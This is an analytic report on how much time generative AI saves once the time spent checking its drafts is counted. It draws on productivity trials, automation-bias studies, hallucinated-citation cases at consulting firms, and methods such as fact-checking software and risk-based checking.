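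An agent can judge a suggested reply in seconds, and the customer soon makes it clear if the answer did not help. The researchers counted problems resolved, not replies drafted, so the result already includes the time agents spent reading suggestions. The gain therefore remained after accounting for checking, though it was much smaller than the 40% in Noy and Zhang's trial. The tool was based on a model older than ChatGPT.

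Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked considerably faster with it, but the quality of their analysis changed little. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the same pattern across trials of professional, legal and academic writing, where AI reliably increased speed but did not always improve quality.

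A trial that ends when students hand in their memos for grading doesn't measure how much of the time saved would remain after the checking a lawyer's motion needs. Before filing, someone has to open each cited decision and confirm that it supports the argument, because the judge and the opponent will look up the cases. Communicators likewise have to check that the company can defend an announcement, even when the draft reads well.

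In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases of long-term illness. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only about 8% of the content. Yet they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 represented their usual practice. Because they were responsible for the patients, they had to verify everything, including what they didn't change.

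That study is small and used ratings instead of measured times. Goh and colleagues timed physicians working through patient cases with or without GPT-4. In Lijo's summary, those with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. They may have spent the extra time considering the AI's ideas as well as checking them. A hospital could reasonably see this as a good result, although it would count as a loss in a study of time savings.

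### From first drafts to finished work

In July 2026, reports circulated that MIT researchers had found that AI productivity claims leave out the time spent checking. Collab365 Spaces' *MIT research says AI productivity claims miss the checking work* attributes the point to "MIT Sloan research and practitioner summaries" but names no researcher or paper and gives no data. It argues that a study overstates the gain if it times only the first draft. It advises readers to record for a week how many minutes they take to reach a first usable draft and how many to reach a version they could send.

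This would show a team how long checking and rework take. To learn whether AI saves time, the team would also have to time similar pieces that people wrote without AI.

In LaMontagne's *AI and Productivity*, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT's FutureTech project, says that companies should measure the whole workflow before they declare a success. He cites work in which the economist Anders Humlum reports that people spend roughly half of their time with AI on managing it. That time includes refining prompts as well as quality control and checks for bias, so the figure doesn't measure checking alone.

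The best data come from Mert Demirer of MIT Sloan with Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that they divided software work into six stages, from writing code to releasing a product. AI tools that complete code or edit it alongside the programmer raised coding activity by 140%. Adding agents that work alone raised the figure to 180%. But programmers using AI started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

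The researchers attribute the gap to human steps that AI had not sped up, such as reviewing changes. This fits the idea of a verification tax, but reviewing is only one of those steps, and some of the additional code may not have been worth releasing. New apps became more common after early 2025 without a matching rise in downloads. The 30% excludes agents that work alone, since these cannot release software directly.

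*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes similar results in data that Faros AI collected on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual programmers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had grown several times faster than their output. These are comparisons over time, not randomised trials, so other changes at the companies may have contributed.

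Time savings look much smaller across whole jobs than in single tasks. Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers at thousands of workplaces, and DropThe reports that their main findings were a 3% time saving and no effect on earnings or working hours. The 3%, about 70 minutes in a 40-hour week, comes from workers' own estimates, while the data on earnings and hours come from official records.

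AI can save a lot of time on particular tasks but only a little across a whole job. If it cuts writing time by 40%, but a person spends only three hours a week on writing that suits it, the saving is 72 minutes, or 3% of the week. Checking could reduce the saving further, but the Danish result would be unsurprising even if nobody checked anything. Working hours can also stay the same when AI saves time, because most employees who finish early start on something else.

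Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined the studies available by May 2025 and estimated an average productivity gain of 17%. They found some evidence that gains are larger in experiments than in studies of ordinary work, possibly in part because experimenters choose self-contained tasks and stop timing when the participant is done. *Queue & AI* recommends that researchers report the full spread of times, including later rework, because an average can look good even if a few errors take a long time to fix.

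### Which tasks keep their gains

| Study | Work | Effect of AI on time | When the clock stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Press releases, reports, emails | 40% less | On submission, with no fact-check |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer support chats | About 12% less per problem | When the problem was resolved |
| Yu and colleagues | Everyday tasks under five minutes | No significant change | When the person finished |
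| Goh and colleagues | Patient cases | About two minutes more per case | When the physician finished |
| Becker and colleagues | Code for mature software projects | 19% more | After another programmer's review |
| METR, returning programmers | Code, with newer tools | 18% less, but unreliable | When the programmer finished the task |

People kept their gains when they could check the AI's work much faster than they could do the task themselves, or when errors hardly mattered. They lost them when the task was very short, when they could already do it quickly, or when they had to verify all of the AI's work however good it was. For communicators, this suggests that AI should save time on social media posts, headline options and longer routine staff notices. It is much less certain to save time on a results announcement or a statement about a lawsuit.

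Differences in skill could also explain these results, since novices gained most in customer support and the programmers whom AI slowed down were experts. But in Noy and Zhang's trial, people who had done well on the first task saved about ten minutes on the second, as much as those who had done badly. Skilled people can evidently save time with AI when nobody requires them to check facts. This supports checking as part of the explanation, although the trials also differed in their models, tasks and length.

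*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers a third account, in which what matters is how much of a task is new to the AI. A person has to explain the new parts and then check the AI's work on them, and on METR's projects this took more time than the AI saved. In communications, a product recall may be new to the AI even if the press officer has handled several. The account is plausible, but METR did not measure novelty, and the observation that familiar tasks went worst refers to tasks familiar to the programmers, not necessarily to the AI.

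### Older results and newer models

None of these randomised trials timed professionals using a model released in 2026. Only Merali's was designed to measure how the results change with the model. In that trial, each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%. At that rate, four years of progress since GPT-3.5 became available through ChatGPT would cut the time that Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT users needed from 16 minutes to about 11.5. They would save less than five more minutes, which is enough time to check three more claims.

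This is a rough projection. Merali's trend ends in 2025, and progress since then may have been faster. The trend may also overstate the effect of better models, because Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. It may therefore include part of the difference between having AI and not having it.

Merali also found that newer models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work. Participants seem to have stopped once the result was good enough. If communicators do the same, a better model will speed up their drafting without making the published version more accurate.

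The older findings that depended on what the AI could do are probably the least reliable now. METR's slowdown is one, and Merali's weak result for tasks with several steps is another, since current models can work through files and software on their own. The result for physicians should hold up better, because the AI's drafts were already good and physicians would still have to read every line of a better model's drafts.

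Better evidence may be slow to arrive, because anyone who tries to repeat these trials will face METR's recruitment problem. To measure how long a press release takes without AI, researchers now have to find communicators who are willing to write one that way, and those who rely on AI most are the most likely to refuse.

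## What happens when checking is skipped or passed on

A user who sends off an AI draft without checking it keeps the whole gross time saving, which in the press release example is 105 minutes instead of 40. Sometimes the draft is fine. When it isn't, a colleague, manager, client or reader has to find and fix the problem, or it turns up later as a published error.

### A worked example

Suppose a communicator uses AI to write a briefing note for a product launch and saves 60 minutes by not checking it. Four colleagues receive the note, notice that some of the figures conflict, and each spend 20 minutes working out which ones to use. If the author saves S minutes and each of n recipients loses L, the organisation's net saving is

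$$S - nL = 60 - 4 \times 20 = -20$$

The organisation is 20 minutes worse off than if the author had written the note without AI. With three recipients, it would have broken even.

If the author had fixed the figures for everyone with 25 minutes of checking, the organisation would have saved 35 minutes instead of losing 20. It gains from any such check that takes less than 80 minutes. But the author loses the time spent checking and gets none of the 80 minutes back, so an author judged on speed has a reason to skip it.

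The 20 minutes must be on top of the time each colleague would have spent on a note written without AI. Passing a check on can also be efficient, since a finance director may confirm in one minute a revenue figure that the author would need half an hour to trace. It is wasteful when four people repeat the same check, or when each assumes that someone else has done it.

Rathbone, writing for the software company Atlassian, gives a harsher example from programming. An author saves five minutes by letting AI describe a code change, and every reviewer then spends 15 minutes working out what matters. Even with one reviewer, this loses more time than it saves, but the figures are an illustration from experience and were not measured.

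In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the reader. One objected to colleagues who send AI content with a note asking the recipient to verify it: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Sending such a note is at least honest, and it warns the reader to be careful. But the whole check is still undone, and if the message goes to four people, the sender is asking all four to do it.

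### Automation bias

Even a user who reads the draft may check it poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which researchers first described in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag and acting on bad advice that it gave. A communicator makes the first mistake by not noticing that an AI draft leaves out a plant closure, and the second by approving an invented market share figure.

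Recent experiments have mostly tested the second kind, and mostly outside office work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers looked at whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The 38 wrong switches give an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments.

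The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert from the start. The experts must therefore have deferred to the AI more than 7% of the time when it contradicted a correct judgment.

A study of mammograms found a far larger effect. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

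| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

One likely reason the two studies differ, apart from how they calculated their rates, is that the tumour experts committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion as they rated the image. Someone checking an AI-written press release is in the radiologists' position, because the draft's figures and emphasis have already been chosen. Like the ten correct suggestions, a month of accurate drafts can also leave a communicator less ready for one that is wrong.

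Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, as the radiologists' results show. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on an identification task. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in the public and 3.9% among the cadets. The cadets' training did not improve their acceptance of correct advice to a similar degree, so some of their advantage may be reluctance to change their minds. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, but the small sample makes the size of that effect very uncertain.

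In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts gave way to wrong advice about 7% of the time whether or not they were hurried, but their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. If communicators behave the same way, those on a deadline will miss about as many errors as usual, but the errors will be more serious. One experiment with tissue samples is weak evidence for this, though, and hurried communicators can also skip the check altogether, which the experts could not.

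*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing the reasons for an AI's answer does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A tired checker is therefore most likely to accept without checking claims such as "Europe's largest maker of industrial pumps", which take an hour to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving users accurate expectations of how well a system performs as a potential remedy.

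Office workers report a similar pattern. In a Microsoft survey summarised by Rathbone, 319 people described 936 uses of AI at work. Those with the most confidence in the AI said they put the least effort into checking its output, while those with the most confidence in their own ability said they put in the most. Checking less may be sensible where the AI is reliable, but the survey can't show how often people's confidence in it was justified.

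In the press release example, the writer saves 43 minutes on average when the check catches 70% of bad drafts. If automation bias cuts the catch rate to 40%, the average saving rises to about 50 minutes, but the share of releases that go out with an error almost doubles, from 6.7% to 12.4%.

### The workslop survey

In 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford's Social Media Lab tried to estimate the monetary cost of the work that recipients do. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers coined "workslop" in Harvard Business Review for AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look polished but have little substance, so the recipient has to repair or complete them.

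BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of the 1,150 full-time American desk workers in the online survey had received workslop in the previous month. Each incident took about two hours to resolve. The report puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, and at $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives the sample as 1,004 and the time as 1 hour 51 minutes. It also reports that respondents considered 15.4% of the work they received to be workslop, and that 53% admitted that some of the work they sent might be workslop.

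The published costs are consistent only if the $186 a month applies to employees who received workslop. Across all 10,000 employees, it would total $22.3 million a year. Across the 40% who were affected, it totals $8.9 million, close to BetterUp's figure. The average for all employees is therefore about $74 a month, so "per employee" is misleading.

A bigger problem is that the $186 includes the recipient's lost time but not the time the sender saved. BetterUp reports that dealing with an incident took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work without AI, though this relies on respondents' guesses about how long another person's work would have taken. If so, the sender avoided about 91 minutes of work and the recipient lost 111. The organisation's net loss is 20 minutes plus whatever time the sender spent with the AI. Leaving that time out, and assuming both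 people earn the same, the net cost is about $34 of the $186. This is still a loss, and it falls on the recipient, who did nothing to cause it.

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, makes the more basic objection that the survey had no question about how much poor work people received from colleagues who had not used AI. People who send careless AI documents might have sent careless documents anyway, and the AI version could even be better. The survey also had no question about good AI-generated work that saved the recipient time. Collins argues that without both comparisons, the survey hasn't measured any loss of productivity.

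The survey question, which Collins reproduces, asked about content that respondents believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, was low quality, or "seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and someone annoyed by a rambling memo may well blame AI. About 10% said receiving workslop made the sender seem more capable and trustworthy, which Collins takes as a sign that some respondents answered carelessly.

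It is also unclear whether the figure of 1 hour 51 minutes is per incident or per month. BetterUp presents it as the time per incident, but Collins describes a question about the time people spent on workslop in the past month. If it is the monthly total, $186 implies pay of about $100 an hour, which is too high for a typical desk worker. Two incidents a month at about $50 an hour is more plausible.

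The objections weaken the dollar figures much more than they weaken the finding that many people receive such work. Workday's 37% also suggests that the burden is real, although Workday and BetterUp both sell remedies for it.

BetterUp's findings about reputation may matter more in the long run than its findings about lost hours. About half of the recipients thought less of the sender's reliability and ability, and 42% trusted the sender less. A respondent in the study of co-workers promised to be "on guard for any future work from that person". Colleagues who lose trust in a sender will check that person's careful drafts too, so one skipped check can raise checking time for months, though no survey has measured the increase.

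### AI debt

*AI Debt*, a preprint from May 2026, argues that studies usually judge generative AI by how much faster the immediate user works. When that user doesn't verify the output properly, judges, teachers, managers, clients and administrative staff have to check, correct or reject it. The term comes from "technical debt" in software engineering, which means the future work that programmers create by taking shortcuts now. AI debt is the accumulated obligation to repair AI-generated work that people produced faster than they validated it.

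This debt has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor. Suppose a press officer publishes an AI-written release with the wrong growth rate. Correcting it on the first morning takes ten minutes, which is the principal. By the end of the week, the sales team has copied the number into a presentation, the web team has put it on the home page and two reporters have printed it. The extra work of correcting these copies is the interest. The press officer is the debtor, but most of the people doing the work are in sales, on the web team and at the newspapers. The paper calls each of them a burden bearer.

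The comparison with debt fits less well here. A borrower who has to repay a loan has a reason to borrow carefully, but the press officer may never learn what harm the error did. Pollution is a closer comparison, and the paper's subtitle refers to "externalities", the economist's term for costs that fall on outsiders. Some unchecked work also does no harm, such as a memo nobody reads, so a company that counted all unverified AI work as debt would overestimate what it owes.

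*AI Debt* presents a framework and reviews existing evidence from law, office work, education, academic publishing and professional services. It contains no new measurements, so it can't show how large the debt is or how fast the interest grows. Its main recommendation, to measure the whole workflow, is the same as Neil Thompson's and doesn't depend on those numbers.

### How managers and staff see it

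Managers often receive unchecked work, and many now describe reviewing AI output as their job. Wharton and GBK Collective's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) is the first in its annual series to compare leaders with entry- and mid-level employees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’*, reports that 72% of its survey respondents at manager level and above said their focus had shifted from creating outputs to managing AI-generated ones. The share was 63% among managers and directors and 82% among vice presidents and more senior executives.

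Unless the researchers weighted the answers, almost half of the leaders must have been vice presidents or above for those two groups to average 72%. Most companies have far more managers than vice presidents, so the share among ordinary managers is probably closer to 63%. "Managing" an output could also mean deciding where to send it without reading it closely.

Leaders and staff disagree about how ready their companies are for AI. According to *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (Business Wire, 2026), the announcement of a survey of 1,416 people, 73% of leaders said AI had significantly changed workflows, compared with 58% of entry- and mid-level employees. The gap was wider on training. 78% of leaders believed employees received enough, but only 56% of those employees agreed.

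The survey question was about AI training in general, so it doesn't show how many people know how to check a draft. Still, a director who wrongly believes the staff are well trained may read their drafts less carefully, while a junior writer who is unsure how to check may count on the director to catch mistakes. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, pointed Lichtenberg to research on "cognitive surrender", which concerns when reviewers stop checking and just sign off. Lichtenberg adds that organisations have not settled who is responsible for the mistakes that get through.

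### Published errors

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report on customer experience and AI agents that included examples of how well-known organisations were using AI. In June 2026 four of those organisations, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, told the Financial Times that the descriptions of their AI were wrong. *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026) describes examples involving AI agents that did not exist or lacked the abilities KPMG claimed. KPMG withdrew the report and, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), opened an investigation.

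GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, found the errors with an automated search for suspicious citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that only five of the 45 citations in KPMG's report were accurate. According to the breakdown quoted by the accounting news site Going Concern, 28 of the other 40 pointed to a real source but had a garbled title or some false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) says the extent of AI's involvement remains unconfirmed. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but the Financial Times verified the errors independently.

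Nobody has published what the episode cost KPMG, but preventing it would have taken little time. At five minutes per citation, an editor could have opened all 45 in under four hours, and an email to each of the four organisations would probably have exposed the false examples. Instead KPMG skipped these checks, the report stayed public for more than seven months, and the checking fell to GPTZero, a newspaper and the organisations that KPMG had misdescribed. At least some of that work would have gone to communicators in those organisations' press offices.

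The second case, described in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), is a report that Deloitte sold to the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, on the province's shortage of nurses and doctors. It cited several nonexistent studies under the names of real researchers. A quick check misses this kind of error, because a search for the researcher turns up a real person in the right field. Only a search for the study reveals the problem. The Independent, a local news outlet, found the false citations, and Deloitte stood by the report's recommendations.

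The province had paid more than a million dollars for the report and then had to wonder which parts of it were sound. The researchers were also harmed, because a government document credited them with work they never did. In Australia, Deloitte bore some of the cost of its mistake by giving a partial refund. KPMG's readers had paid nothing for its report, so they had no fee to recover, however much time they spent on it.

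Other firms have since faced similar accusations. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes publications meant to win consulting work in the Middle East, and TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* dates them between 2024 and 2026. In November, Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026) reported up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies in an Accenture paper.

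These cases do not show how common such errors are. Investigators look for them in famous firms' public reports, which list their sources and whose errors make news. The same faults in an internal memo would never come to light. But the KPMG and PwC reports were marketing, which makes them closer to communicators' work than a court filing is. Withdrawing the reports may not stop their errors from spreading. In The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*, GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", errors that people and AI systems repeat because they came from a firm with a good name. A communicator who traces a claim to a KPMG report may reasonably check no further.

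## How checking can be made cheaper

At a minute and a half per claim, a release with 30 claims takes 45 minutes to check. A communications team can shorten this by making each check quicker, for example by putting the evidence next to each claim. It can also check fewer claims, but then it needs a reason to trust the rest.

### Drafting from approved material

A team can give the AI a file of approved facts and tell it to use only those. For Northfield, the pump maker, the file might contain the revenue from the accounts, the opening dates of the plants, and the market report that supports the phrase "Europe's largest". Tracing that phrase to its source may take an hour the first time, but a checker can then confirm it against the file in seconds, at least until the next market report comes out. If the file takes five hours to build and saves 20 minutes per release, the team recovers the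 time after 15 releases.

Models cite sources unreliably when they write from memory. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models to support 144 claims with citations without letting them look anything up. Database searches could confirm the existence of at most 47.5% of any model's citations, though some of the unconfirmed ones may have been real. The models were also fairly old.

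Giving a model the source document helps, but someone still has to compare the draft with it, because models add material that isn't in it. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test by Vectara in which models summarised a document. GPT-4.1, which is a year and a half old, had a hallucination rate of 5.6%. The newest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models all did worse, with rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

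The file is least useful for news. A company usually puts out a release because something has just happened, so often nobody has approved the most important claim yet. A mistake in the file is also worse than a mistake in a draft, because it goes into every release and the checkers have been told to trust the file.

### Linking claims to evidence

Some tools attach the supporting passage to each claim, so that the checker compares two pieces of text instead of searching for one. This removes most of the search time, but the checker still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that does this for scientific papers. It found 91% of the passages that a human annotator considered the best evidence, but nearly half of the passages it returned were not among them. The AI steps took at most 6.3 minutes per paper, and fetching the references usually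 took longer. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) describes a similar tool for general text, which takes 30 seconds to a minute to process five to seven sentences. The communicator can do other work while the tool runs.

A link is only useful if the page exists and supports the claim, and software can test whether the page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 5% to 18% of the links from ten AI systems were dead, and that 3% to 13% had probably never existed. They then gave three models an 83-line link checker and let them correct their own answers. Dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits.

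Whether a source supports a claim is much harder to test. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC had 14 models write cited reports on research questions. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A checker who only confirmed that each page was on topic would miss most of these failures. *ReportBench* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's Deep Research, which credited a method to a researcher named Kulkarni. The cited paper described the method, but Kulkarni was not one of its authors and had written a different paper on the same subject.

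The PwC figures may exaggerate the problem. An AI judge scored the claims and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some it may not have been meant to support. A comparison within the study is more informative because the same judge scored both conditions. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is another argument for giving the AI a few good sources instead of the whole web.

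Showing evidence beside a claim can also make people less careful. *HoT* (2025) reports a timed test in which 63 students judged whether AI answers to maths and reading questions were right. Some saw answers with the key facts highlighted and matched to the question.

| | Plain answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
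| Wrong answers caught | 72% | 55% |

The highlighting would save about seven and a half minutes over 30 claims, but the share of errors that get through would rise from 28% to 45%. Highlighting improves overall accuracy if more than about three-quarters of the answers are right, which is normally true of the claims in an AI draft. But it does so because people accept correct claims more readily, which doesn't help a company worried about one wrong profit figure.

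*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that showed 26 researchers which claims in an AI answer had evidence behind them. The researchers trusted the answers less as a result, but they edited the text much as they did with ordinary citations, because they were short of time and the tool was slow and complicated. It might help to have the checker copy the supporting words from the source into a record. Copying takes longer, but it is hard to do without opening the source, and a listed company may need the record anyway.

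### Models that leave gaps

A model that writes "source needed" instead of guessing the size of the European pump market shows the writer what needs checking. Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess, but one that rarely guesses at remembered facts can still misstate a supplied document. Gemini 4 Argon has one of the lowest guess rates, at 4%, yet its hallucination rate on Vectara's summaries was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that rarely guesses should therefore reduce the time spent checking background facts more than the time spent comparing a draft with its source.

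*Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, reports on 1,110 comments that Google engineers wrote in the third quarter of 2025. Because their AI tools did not signal uncertainty, the engineers had to treat every answer as possibly wrong. They complained about checking in all ten of the most common uses of AI, from writing code to learning.

Gaps also take time to fill. The benchmarks measure errors and refusals but not how long it takes to deal with them, so they can't show which model leaves a communicator with the least work.

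### Automatic fact-checking

A second model can compare each claim with its source and flag the ones that lack support, so a person only has to read those. The usual test is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given text. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell a checker called GauntletScore, report that it has a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, level with the best published result. That figure is the average of the 81.9% of supported claims it accepted and the 77.2% of unsupported claims it caught.

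In a 30-claim release with a 1% error rate per claim, these rates would produce between five and six flags. Checking them would take about eight minutes instead of 45. If the person resolves every flag correctly, the chance that the release goes out with an error would fall from 26% to about 7%.

Because errors are rare, only about one in 24 of the flags would mark a real mistake, and a person who sees 23 false alarms for each error may stop taking the flags seriously. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests AI tools for checking citations, concludes that they are worth using only where errors are common or where a person filters out the false alarms. It also finds that they cost about a hundred times as much as simple rule-based tools. That is still only cents per citation, far less than the cost of a minute and a half of someone's time.

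When a tool gives one verdict on a whole text, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that splits each peer review comment into an average of 3.3 factual premises, and one false alarm can mark the entire comment as wrong. A checker with a false alarm rate of only 5% per claim would reject 79% of flawless releases containing 30 claims each. The checker has to show which claims it flagged, or the person will have to recheck everything.

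Teams could also use the software to clear claims instead of flagging them. In the GauntletScore test, two fast models both classified the same 20% of claims as supported, with high confidence, and 98.7% of those claims were supported. Skipping a fifth of the claims in the release would save nine minutes. The cleared claims in the release should be even more reliable, since 22% of the test claims were unsupported and a typical release would contain far fewer errors.

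The test is easier than checking in practice because it supplies the text to check against, whereas a communicator often has to find the source first. GauntletScore also caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported claims in summaries of long news articles, probably the test material closest to a press release. Fahn and Li point to evidence that people check less carefully once an algorithm has made a first pass, so unflagged claims may get no attention.

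### When two models make the same mistake

Suppose Northfield once overstated its headcount in a release that many websites copied. The drafting model repeats the number, and the checking model, which was trained on the same websites, approves it. Their agreement is almost no evidence that the number is right, since both got it from the same source.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they share errors like this far more often than chance would produce. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their errors matched. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

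Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same in newer models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If two models each err in 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, so the second model misses roughly 60% of the first one's mistakes instead of 8%.

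Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models $\rho$ was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same company. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

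A different type of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper models built only to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of the cheaper model's confident errors.

These studies used quizzes and quality ratings. Errors may be less correlated when both models are given the source, so the 60% is not an estimate for press releases. But if the models share any errors, the 7% in the release example is too optimistic. The accounts, a spreadsheet and the person quoted are safer checks than a second model, because they don't share the first model's training.

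### Checking by risk

A checker can also spend the time where an error would do most harm. Of the 30 claims in the release, suppose the checker picks the ten whose failure would be most serious, such as the profit figure, the forecast and the quotation from a customer. Checking those takes 15 minutes instead of 45. If each of the other 20 has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

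$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

With a better model that gets only 0.1% of claims wrong, it is 2%.

The 18% chance of an error applies only to the claims that matter least. Suppose a mistake takes 20 hours to fix in one of the ten serious claims and half an hour in one of the others. At a 1% error rate, spending 15 minutes checking the ten serious claims avoids two hours of repair work on average, while spending another 30 minutes on the other 20 would avoid only six minutes. At 0.1%, checking even the serious claims avoids just 12 minutes of repair work, less than the 15 minutes it takes, so legal duties and reputation become stronger reasons to check than saving time.

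Risk-based checking also combines well with software. The table's assumptions are a 1% error rate per claim, GauntletScore's average rates, independent errors, and a person who makes no mistakes.

| Method | Human time | Chance of an error anywhere | Chance of an error in the ten serious claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 min | 26% | 10% |
| Software, then a person checks the flags | 8 min | 7% | 2% |
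| A person checks the ten serious claims | 15 min | 18% | 0% |
| A person checks those ten, software and flags for the rest | 21 min | 4% | 0% |
| A person checks everything | 45 min | 0% | 0% |

Software alone looks better than risk-based checking if all errors count equally, but it leaves a 2% chance of a serious error. Combining the two takes less than half the time of a full check.

The method depends on ranking the claims well. A junior writer may consider a customer's job title harmless, not knowing that the customer has just been dismissed. The method also misses omissions, because the checker can only rank what is in the draft. A team can guard against poor ranking by also checking two of the remaining 20 claims at random, which adds three minutes. After 100 releases it would have checked 200 of these lower-ranked claims, and if all were correct, it could be 95% confident that their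 error rate was below about 1.5%.

Some people already do something similar. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 25% of participants said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error, and 11% did not check at all. One participant was more likely to check when an answer seemed illogical, but that is a weak guide for polished drafts, in which the errors usually sound reasonable.

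### Choosing tasks that are quick to check

Some work takes far less time to check than to do. An editor can reject 18 of 20 headline ideas in a minute. Cutting an approved 800-word article to 200 words by hand takes a while, but a checker can quickly compare the two versions because every claim should already be in the longer one. Pulling 40 figures into a table is also faster to check than to do if a spreadsheet can confirm the totals.

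Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on because people could judge the results in seconds. Stanford research on tens of thousands of software engineers, cited in Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), found productivity gains of 35% to 40% on simple new tasks, but often 10% or less on complicated old code. Ease of checking is only one possible reason for that difference.

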